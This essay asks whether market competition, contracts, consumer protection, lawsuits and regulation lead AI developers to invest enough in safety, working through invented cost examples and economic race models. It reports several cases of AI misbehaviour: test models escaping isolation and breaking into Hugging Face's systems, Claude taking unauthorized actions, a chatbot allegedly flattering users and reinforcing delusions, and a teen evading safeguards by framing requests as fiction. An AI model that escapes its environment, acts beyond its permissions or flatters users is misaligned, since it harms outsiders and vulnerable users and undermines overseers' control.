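# Market competition and democratic control over AI developers' safety investment

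## What is safety investment, and who can decide how much of it there is?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from very large amounts of data in a process called training. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These frontier developers sell access to their models, use them internally, and compete for customers, staff and capital. Their models may give bad medical advice, help criminals break into computer networks, or act in ways that the developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. Developers can make these harms less likely, but doing so takes resources, and somebody has to decide how much to commit.

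Economists and lawyers have long argued over who should decide how much to invest in the safety of cars, drugs and power stations. In an ordinary market the seller decides, under pressure from customers who can go elsewhere, and courts and regulators step in where that pressure is too weak. AI may not fit this pattern. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. Neither Hugging Face nor anyone else had bought those models, so they had no customers to exert that pressure.

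### What a developer gives up

Safety investment is whatever a developer gives up to make its AI less harmful: computing power, staff, money, time and potential revenue. It does not measure results, so a large investment could achieve little and a small one could prevent a great deal of harm. Investment is still the part that customers, courts and governments can raise or lower, and it is easier to observe than a disaster that did not happen.

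Safety work competes with a developer's other activities most directly over computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among research on new capabilities, research on safety, and serving customers, so any extra share for safety has to come out of the other two. If Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, an aggregator's summary of press interviews, has the figure right, OpenAI has moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. Safeguards also take computing power to run. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system, which reads the reasoning a model produces before it acts, adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

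Safety investment also includes staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams while its product teams stopped developing new features. Time for testing is another form of investment. In August 2026, OpenAI halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses.

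A developer can also delay the release of a finished model. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) cites as a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Or the developer can decline to sell a capability to most buyers, as Anthropic did when it limited access to its model Mythos in April 2026. A developer loses some weeks or months of sales when it delays a model, but it loses revenue from a withheld capability for as long as the restriction lasts.

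Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add the possible loss of first-mover advantage, meaning the lasting gain in customers, data or capability from deploying before rivals. But they note that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find entering late is more often an advantage than entering early. If being first is worth little in AI, developers lose little by delaying, and much of the worry about competition diminishes.

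Safety investment is hard to measure because the same work can also serve commercial goals. Making a product more reliable protects people, but it also pleases paying customers. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that firms competing to build a better coding assistant may end up with more controllable models without aiming at safety. Strictly, a developer gives something up only when it does more than its commercial interest would have led it to do anyway, and that extra portion is hard to identify from outside the firm.

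### Spending, training, internal use and release

The level of safety investment depends on several decisions made at different times. They include how much to budget for safety and whether to train a more capable model. Once the model exists, the developer decides whether its own staff may use it, and then whether to release it to customers. "Deployment" here means either internal use or release. OpenAI's published procedure follows the same order, from research in closed environments to internal deployment and then external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

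The source of a safety budget matters as well as its size. In Gan's model, taking computing power from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but makes customers wait for better models. Gan estimates that if racing ahead at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety early lowers it to 51 percent. With a starting chance of 25 percent, the same shift lowers it to 14 percent. The starting chances are assumptions, so these figures show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

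Anthropic's delay of the first training stage of its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027, is an example of a developer deciding whether to train. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

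Internal use should be considered separately because a developer's best model is also a tool for building the next one. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait slows Anthropic's research but takes nothing directly from customers.

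Customers see only the release, so their purchases can directly influence the decision to release but affect earlier decisions only indirectly, if at all. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, before a cautious buyer could have refused to buy anything.

### Who can make these decisions

If no one else intervenes, a developer decides for itself how much to invest in safety, influenced by its customers and rivals. That influence can raise investment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Competition can also lower investment through a race to the bottom,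 in which each firm reduces safety because its rivals may, and all end up with less than they would jointly choose. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026 as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Courts get involved after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reported. No court had ruled on the allegations. But a lawsuit can change safety investment well beyond the case itself, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

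Regulators can act earlier. Bryan and Teodoridis give them three basic options, which are to restrict a technology in advance, withdraw it from the market once it proves harmful, or make its developer liable. They lean towards liability while a technology is young, because regulators know too little to write good rules. The European Union's first proposal for an AI law, from 2021, for example, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, which now dominate the field. They think advance restrictions suit only harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Amodei would go further. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants legislation to bar the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match.

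Firms may instead bind themselves by agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers promise not to exceed common capability limits until they can monitor AI behaviour better. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says it has already accepted independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary arrangement between leading developers and the US government.

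Finally, the public may decide. A collective decision is a choice that a body with public authority, such as a legislature or an agency, makes for everyone. Democratic control is narrower because it requires that body to answer to the people affected, through elections or direct participation. A regulator's rule is a collective decision, but an agency that writes technical standards with little oversight is only loosely under democratic control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's position that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

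Most proposals combine these methods. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends both collective action among developers and government measures that change developers' incentives as ways to slow development.

### Contract, consumer protection and public goods

Three terms from economics help in judging who should decide. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars in 2018. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. In AI, the equivalent of the pedestrian is the outsider, someone who neither buys nor uses an AI system but is harmed or protected by it. Information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows much more than the other about what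 is being exchanged, as a developer usually does about its own model's faults. A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person's use does not diminish. A flood barrier, for example, protects all the houses behind it, whether or not their owners helped pay for it, and protecting one house does not reduce the protection of the others.

The contract argument rests on consent. Suppose a bank buys a model to screen transactions, and both the bank and the developer understand how often the model fails. They can agree on the price, the amount of testing, and who pays when something goes wrong. If a regulator then requires more safety, the bank has to buy protection it had already judged not worth the money. Askell and colleagues explain that when firms and customers have accurate information and customers prefer safer products, an unsafe product sells less or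 at a lower price, and its maker's reputation suffers. Developers then invest in safety up to the point where buyers no longer find more of it worth the price. On this argument, no one else needs to intervene when the risks affect only the buyer and the developer.

Advocates of consumer protection can accept that reasoning and still deny that it describes most buyers. Passengers cannot inspect an aeroplane's software, and users of large AI models are worse placed, since even specialists have trouble explaining why such a model produces a given answer. Buyers who cannot tell a safe model from a risky one will not pay extra for the safe one, so a developer that spends more on safety cannot recover the money. Buyers also lack bargaining power. Someone who opens a chatbot account must accept the standard terms or go without, so even a user who understands a risk cannot negotiate over it. The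 remedies include compulsory disclosure, minimum standards, and rights that users cannot sign away, all of which try to give buyers what they would have obtained if they had been able to judge the risks and bargain.

The public goods argument concerns safety measures that protect many people besides the buyers. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects everyone the weapon might have reached. The developer cannot charge them all for this protection, because it cannot exclude those who refuse to pay. Each person does best by letting others contribute, so voluntary payments fall short of what the protection is worth to all of them together, even if everyone is well informed. Better labels and fairer contracts do not fix this shortfall. The usual remedy is compulsion through taxes or rules, which requires a body with authority to decide for people who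 were never offered anything to buy.

### A safeguard that costs $20m: an invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. A developer can add a safeguard to its model for $20m a year. The safeguard lowers expected losses, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, cutting the yearly chance of a $3bn accident by one percentage point is worth $30m a year to the people who would have suffered it. Three groups share the benefits.

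| Who benefits | Fall in expected losses per year | Running total | Compared with the $20m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers who understand the risk | $8m | $8m | $12m short |
| Users who cannot judge the risk | $7m | $15m | $5m short |
| Outsiders | $30m | $45m | $25m more than the cost |

The safeguard is worth building because it costs $20m and saves $45m. But the business customers will pay at most $8m more for the model, and the other users will pay nothing for a benefit they cannot see, so a developer that considers only its revenue will leave the safeguard out. Suppose a consumer protection law works perfectly and the users become as well informed as the businesses. Buyers will then pay up to $15m more, which is still too little for the developer to build the safeguard. A regulator responsible only for protecting buyers would even be right to reject it, because it costs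 $5m more than it saves them.

Only the outsiders' $30m could change the developer's decision. If the outsiders are 30 million people who each gain a dollar a year, none has a reason to contribute and nobody could collect the money cheaply. But if one large outsider, such as an electricity company, stood to gain $25m of the $30m, it could cover the missing $12m itself and still gain $13m. The developer would also pay the full $20m if it expected a court to make it compensate outsiders in full for their losses, because the safeguard would then save it $30m in damages.

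The argument needed for the safeguard depends on its price. Below $8m, informed customers would pay for it by contract. Between $8m and $15m, good consumer protection would be enough. Between $15m and $45m, the case depends on counting the benefit to outsiders. Above $45m, the safeguard costs more than it saves, and a legislature that required it would be wasting money. This reasoning counts a dollar of loss equally whoever suffers it, which some people would dispute. It also assumes that protection is known to be worth $30m to outsiders, but no purchase reveals that value, and it is likely to be the hardest figure to estimate. If it were actually $4m, the total would be $19m, and the developer would be right to leave the safeguard out.

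## Which safety will customers pay for, and when do they need protection?

The contract argument works best for a buyer such as a travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency has to deal with a complaint, a refund or a fine. The agency can count these errors and pay more for a model that makes fewer.

### How businesses pay for fewer errors

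Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of market mathematically, using competing travel agencies as an example. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the AI model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms decide how much to produce. The provider and the firms each maximise profit, anticipating how the others will respond at later stages.

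The model depends on a formula for what it costs a firm to produce one unit, such as one booking:

c = a + b/n^β

Here c is the cost per unit, including the cost of accidents such as bad advice. The term a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra accident cost that safety training can reduce. The variable n is the amount of safety data behind the model, and it equals 1 when nobody has added any. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates.

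Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is $5.00, b is $0.80 and β is 0.5. A booking then costs $5.80 with no added safety data, $5.40 with four times as much data and $5.20 with sixteen times as much. Each halving of the accident cost takes four times as much data as the last, so the firm stops when another batch would cost more than it saves. In Tsoy's full version, n combines the provider's data with the firm's own, which counts for more because it fits the firm's task better. Each firm therefore has a target level of safety and adds only enough data to reach it from the level the provider supplies.

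Competition raises each firm's safety target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals, and because the rivals lose those sales, the industry gains less than the firm does. For five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. With β at 0.5, each firm then aims for about 75 percent more safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

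This result is weaker than it may seem, because the level that maximises industry profit could itself be too low. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the value consumers get from the products. The five firms in the example fall slightly short of that level, and would exceed it only if their products were more alike, above roughly 0.6 on the scale. A market with more firms is not necessarily safer either. When more firms share the market, each sells less and saves less from having a safer model, so each firm's target falls. But the provider invests more, because the same training then serves more customers.

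The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays the whole cost of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it $1m and save each of the five firms $300,000. The training is worth $1.5m, so it should go ahead. But if each firm bargains separately and keeps half of its saving, the provider collects only $750,000 and doesn't do the training. The firms would all gain if each paid a little more, but they can't arrange this while they bargain separately. The provider always does too little safety training while its customers still add their own. Once it does so much that they add none, it could do either too little or too much, because rivalry among the firms also increases what they will pay for safety.

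Tsoy finds that a provider invests more in safety when it sells subscriptions than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage fees discourage use and leave the provider with a smaller share of the gain. Who bears the cost of accidents doesn't affect the amount of safety training if the total cost stays the same, because a provider that has to take over part of the cost raises its fees to match. The contract argument predicts this result when the parties know the costs and can bargain.

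A compulsory safety minimum, either for the provider's model or for the firms' finished products, never reduces total safety investment in the model. (Laufer and colleagues use different assumptions and reach a different result for weak rules.) But a minimum that is too strict can make the AI unprofitable, so firms stop using it or the provider leaves the market.

Tsoy has not tested these theoretical results against data on real firms. More importantly, Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only "lower-impact errors". The argument depends on this exclusion because, in its formula, accidents rise in proportion to use and decline smoothly as safety data accumulates. A travel agency can estimate its rate of bad answers from a few thousand conversations, but it has no comparable data on a disaster that has never happened, and most of the victims would not be its customers.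 So the finding that competing customers invest heavily in safety gives no reason to think they would pay for protection against, say, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The model also includes harm from an accident only when it falls on the firm, through lost reputation or a penalty. If a traveller follows bad advice, loses money and never learns why, the agency loses nothing. Businesses will therefore pay to protect their own customers only to the extent that those customers or the law can punish them for not doing so.

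### Why careful products can disappear

Ordinary users are in a worse position than the agency because they rarely see enough of a model's behaviour to judge it. The economist George Akerlof explained what can happen in such a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). His main example was used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers don't.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose half of the chatbots on sale have had careful safety testing and half have not. A user who could tell them apart would pay $30 a month for a careful one and $15 for a careless one. The careful chatbot costs $24 a month to provide and the careless one $10. Since users cannot tell which is which, they offer the average value, $22.50. This does not cover the careful developer's costs, so it cuts its testing or leaves the market. Users then realise that only careless chatbots remain, and the price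 falls to $15. Careful chatbots disappear even though each was worth $6 a month more than it cost to provide, compared with $5 for a careless one.

Akerlof recognised that markets have ways to limit this problem, including guarantees and brand names. A brand works best for faults that customers notice. If a coding assistant keeps breaking programs, its users will find out within days and tell others. A developer's reputation is a much weaker guide to failures that are rare, or that harm only a few unusually vulnerable people.

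Independent testing can help with some of these. An opinion article in The New Republic cites a March 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which compared how ten chatbots responded to users planning violent attacks. Anthropic's Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help and the only one that tried to dissuade the users. Customers who care about this can now use the results to choose a chatbot. But the comparison covers only one kind of failure, and a new version of any of the ten could behave differently.

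Consumer protection law also helps careful developers by punishing false claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Without such a rule, a careless developer could make the same claims about its testing as a careful one, and users would have no reason to believe either.

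Eight US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing while it weakened safeguards to prioritise revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. If they are right, users lost protection and OpenAI's rivals lost some of the sales that better testing should have earned them.

Akerlof's used-car sellers know which cars are bad, but an AI developer may not know what is wrong with its own model, which makes the problem harder. According to The New Republic, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that some capabilities may become apparent only after it has deployed a model. A rule against deception can stop a developer from claiming more confidence than it has, but it cannot make it disclose a fault that nobody has found.

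### What the standard terms say

A guarantee would address both difficulties. A developer that promised to pay for its model's mistakes would have a reason to look for them, and a careless developer could not afford to make the same promise. But developers' standard terms for individual users disclaim most responsibility for mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI's terms offered its service "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of fees. Someone who lost $50,000 by following a chatbot's tax advice could expect to recover very little under these terms.

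Business customers got more protection. Both companies promised to defend them against claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property, and limited most other liability to about a year's fees, which could be millions of dollars for a large customer. A very large customer can also negotiate its own contract. The New Republic reports that two business clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic has good reason to listen to either of them. But the standard indemnity covers copyright disputes and not accidents, so it wouldn't help a company whose chatbot had given a patient bad medical advice.

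Developers can reasonably defend these limits. They have hundreds of millions of users and know almost nothing about what any of them will do with an answer. If they had to insure everyone against every loss, they would need to charge much more or stop offering free accounts, and many users would prefer a cheap service that they use at their own risk. But the defence is weaker because users had no real chance to express that preference. Few people read the terms, so a developer would win few customers by offering better ones, and developers do not compete on them.

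The European Union addresses this through its 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which applies to terms the consumer had no opportunity to negotiate. Such a term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage, contrary to good faith. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, starting with those that exclude or limit a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury. But courts do not use the directive to review the price or the main subject of the contract if the wording is clear. The directive also does not protect businesses.

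US law gives sellers more freedom. They can usually disclaim implied warranties, which are promises of basic quality that the law otherwise adds to a sale, and courts enforce terms unless they find them grossly one-sided. In both places the law affects safety indirectly. Striking out a liability cap makes a developer pay more when inadequate testing leads to harm, but does not require it to test anything.

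### Harms that users misjudge

Even with clear terms and honest advertising, users could be harmed if they misjudged their own interests. Economists call this harm an "internality". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) defines internalities as cases in which people act against their own interest because of misinformation, poor self-control, biased thinking, or a tendency to abandon their plans. For example, someone might plan to use a chatbot for homework and end up talking to it until three in the morning every night.

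Guerreiro and colleagues' main model helps explain why this affects safety investment. A single developer sells an AI system to households that know it may harm them. A household will pay at most the value of using the system minus the harm it expects. If use is worth $40 a month and the expected harm is $10, the household will pay up to $30. A safeguard that prevented $8 of the harm would let the developer charge $38, so the developer would add it at any cost below $8. The developer also has a reason to test the system on a small group first, because it can withdraw the product if the harm turns out to exceed the benefit.

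Now suppose that households ignore the harm. They will pay $40 with or without the safeguard, so the developer earns nothing extra by adding it. The developer also has no commercial reason to test for a harm that does not affect the price. Competition would not necessarily correct this, since a rival that added the safeguard would have higher costs and no additional customers.

Internalities therefore differ from the lemons problem. A person who uses a flattering chatbot every day knows what it is like and may prefer it for that reason, but misjudges its effect on them. The eight states base much of their case on this. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. If the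 states are right, customers favored ChatGPT for a feature that harmed them.

The business model can make this worse. The New Republic reports that an OpenAI researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in the free version of ChatGPT, alleging that the company risked copying social media's practice of maximising the time people spend on a service. Anthropic's filing describes individual users as a route to business sales, because people who like Claude encourage their employers to buy it. That gives the company a reason to please users, but not necessarily to protect them from effects they do not notice. Anthropic acknowledges in the same filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood".

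The FTC's power over unfair practices fits internalities better than its power over deception, because a practice can be unfair even when nobody has lied. Congress requires that the practice cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. For chatbots, the main dispute is likely to be whether consumers can reasonably avoid the injury. A warning that the system makes mistakes may be enough for a healthy adult who wants a recipe, but it is hard to see how it would help someone who has come to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that everyone else is lying to them.

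### Children and the families' lawsuits

The contract argument is weakest for children. It relies on consent, and US law generally lets minors cancel their contracts on the grounds that they can't reliably judge what they are agreeing to. Parents are supposed to judge for them, but usually cannot see their children's conversations with the AI.

The first prominent case was Garcia v. Character Technologies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with fictional personalities. She alleged that her 14-year-old son had become obsessed with one of the chatbots before he killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and Google,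 which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The case still showed other developers that a family's claim could survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Raine v. OpenAI). Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the parents accuse the company of designing a defective product and failing to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It responded in November 2025 that Raine had misused the service and broken its terms, which forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm. It also cited a term telling users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of factual information.

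The contract argument, applied to Raine, who was 16, depends on who could have prevented the harm. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, by Orlins, a public defender who campaigns on the issue, summarises his parents' complaint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards by saying he was writing a story, and that he had used it without his parents' consent. But if the allegation about the flags is true, OpenAI had a warning that his parents never received, and it could have acted on it more easily than anyone else.

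The case seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour before any trial. Thubron reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit with several changes, including a ban on ChatGPT discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later. Seven more families and users sued in California in November 2025, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more that month. In one of them, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT alerted nobody when he asked it about ending his life, 23 days before he died. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe.

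A family can sue only after something has gone wrong, and a settlement may leave the product unchanged for everyone else. The Habibs want a remedy that would protect all children before harm occurs, which is closer to regulation than to compensation.

### What the states and the FTC can change

Public authorities can ask for such remedies more easily because they act for all consumers at once. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they seek damages, civil penalties and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works. Several also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children under 13.

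OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. Outlook India notes that the allegations may concern events before that change, and that the states do not accept that the new safeguards make the chatbot safe enough. Florida sued in June and California in November.

Such lawsuits could cost a developer enough to affect its budget. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the states sued OpenAI. However, only eight attorneys general joined the OpenAI suit, compared with 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

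The FTC is at an earlier stage. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said it would examine whether the companies had broken the laws on unfair and deceptive practices and would probably look at AI systems that escape their developers' control.

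In mid-October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also required Anthropic executives to testify. By 4 November, the agency had announced no formal action against either company.

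An investigation can influence a developer even if no penalty follows. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned investors the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, objects to treating AI tools as if they were people and thinks companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do, even when a system acts unexpectedly.

Some of what the authorities now want would mostly protect outsiders rather than customers. The states have asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Action over the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems would also mostly benefit outsiders. Consumer protection law lets the authorities start these cases quickly, without waiting for Congress. But its usual tests are whether a buyer was misled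 or could have avoided an injury, and they are of little use when the victim is a hacked company that bought nothing.

### Is this paternalism?

Critics of consumer protection object that it overrides people's choices for their own good. Many adults want a chatbot that is cheap, frank, or willing to discuss disturbing subjects, and they may fully understand the risks. A compulsory safeguard makes them pay for protection they do not want or removes a service they value. Regulators also make mistakes, and they may give more weight to a tragedy in the news than to the many people the same chatbot helped. Critics also worry that this reasoning has no clear limit, since officials could describe almost any purchase they dislike as a misjudgment.

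Much of consumer protection survives this objection because it does not override a choice. A person who buys a chatbot because of a false claim about its testing has not chosen the product they received, so punishing the claim respects their judgment. Similarly, a user has hardly chosen a liability cap that they never read and could not have negotiated. The objection also has little force for children, because almost everyone thinks adults should protect them from some of their own decisions.

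Internalities are harder, because there the law does question what an adult wants. The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues (2003) proposed a test, "asymmetric paternalism", which favours measures that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to people who are not. The break reminders that OpenAI has added to ChatGPT pass this test. Someone who is happy with a long conversation loses a second closing the message, while someone who has lost track of time may stop. A limit on adults' hours of use would fail, because it would seriously restrict people who had good reasons to continue.

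Restrictions on what adults can discuss are the hardest case. A rule that stopped ChatGPT from talking about suicide with anyone might prevent some deaths, but it would also turn away people who want to talk about it and feel unable to tell anyone they know. Applying the rule only to children avoids most of that problem, but the developer then has to find out which users are children, and adults may have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

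## When does competition between developers reduce safety?

In Tsoy's model, the travel agencies compete with one another but all buy their AI from a single provider. Real AI developers have rivals, which can win customers or a technical lead while a careful developer is still testing. Researchers have modelled this race in several ways and repeatedly found that it can push developers to take more risk than they would jointly choose. The researchers disagree about when that happens, and under some conditions competing developers may release their systems too late.

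### Trading safety for speed

The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish their AIs.

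A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. For each team, a rival's success is as good as its own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot, so a team gains little by cutting precautions. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching another team win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it does win, which is ε multiplied by its 1/n chance of winning. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

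s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still face a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues did not expect. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give no risk when nobody knows anything about capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Openness about progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, although at low enmity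 and low μ it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting precautions, is high. In that case, the weaker teams cut precautions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity between teams of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. With a μ of 1, it rises from 56 to 72 percent.

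These percentages apply to a simple, one-time race in which precautions always slow developers down and nobody learns anything along the way. Three models from 2026 change those assumptions.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. If more firms split the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

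They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, each can expect to lose by achieving AGI, yet they all still race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

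Suppose several firms are racing to build AGI, and a safe AGI is worth $100bn to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others. A catastrophe would cost every firm $200bn, and its probability is 40 percent whichever firm wins. The winner's expected loss is $20bn, because a 60 percent chance of gaining $100bn is worth $60bn and a 40 percent chance of losing $200bn costs $80bn. Every other firm's expected loss is the full $80bn. Each firm would therefore rather win the race than let a rival win, although all of them would be better off if none of them built AGI.

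*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, the mathematics investors use to value the choice of when to invest. Under some conditions, firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money.

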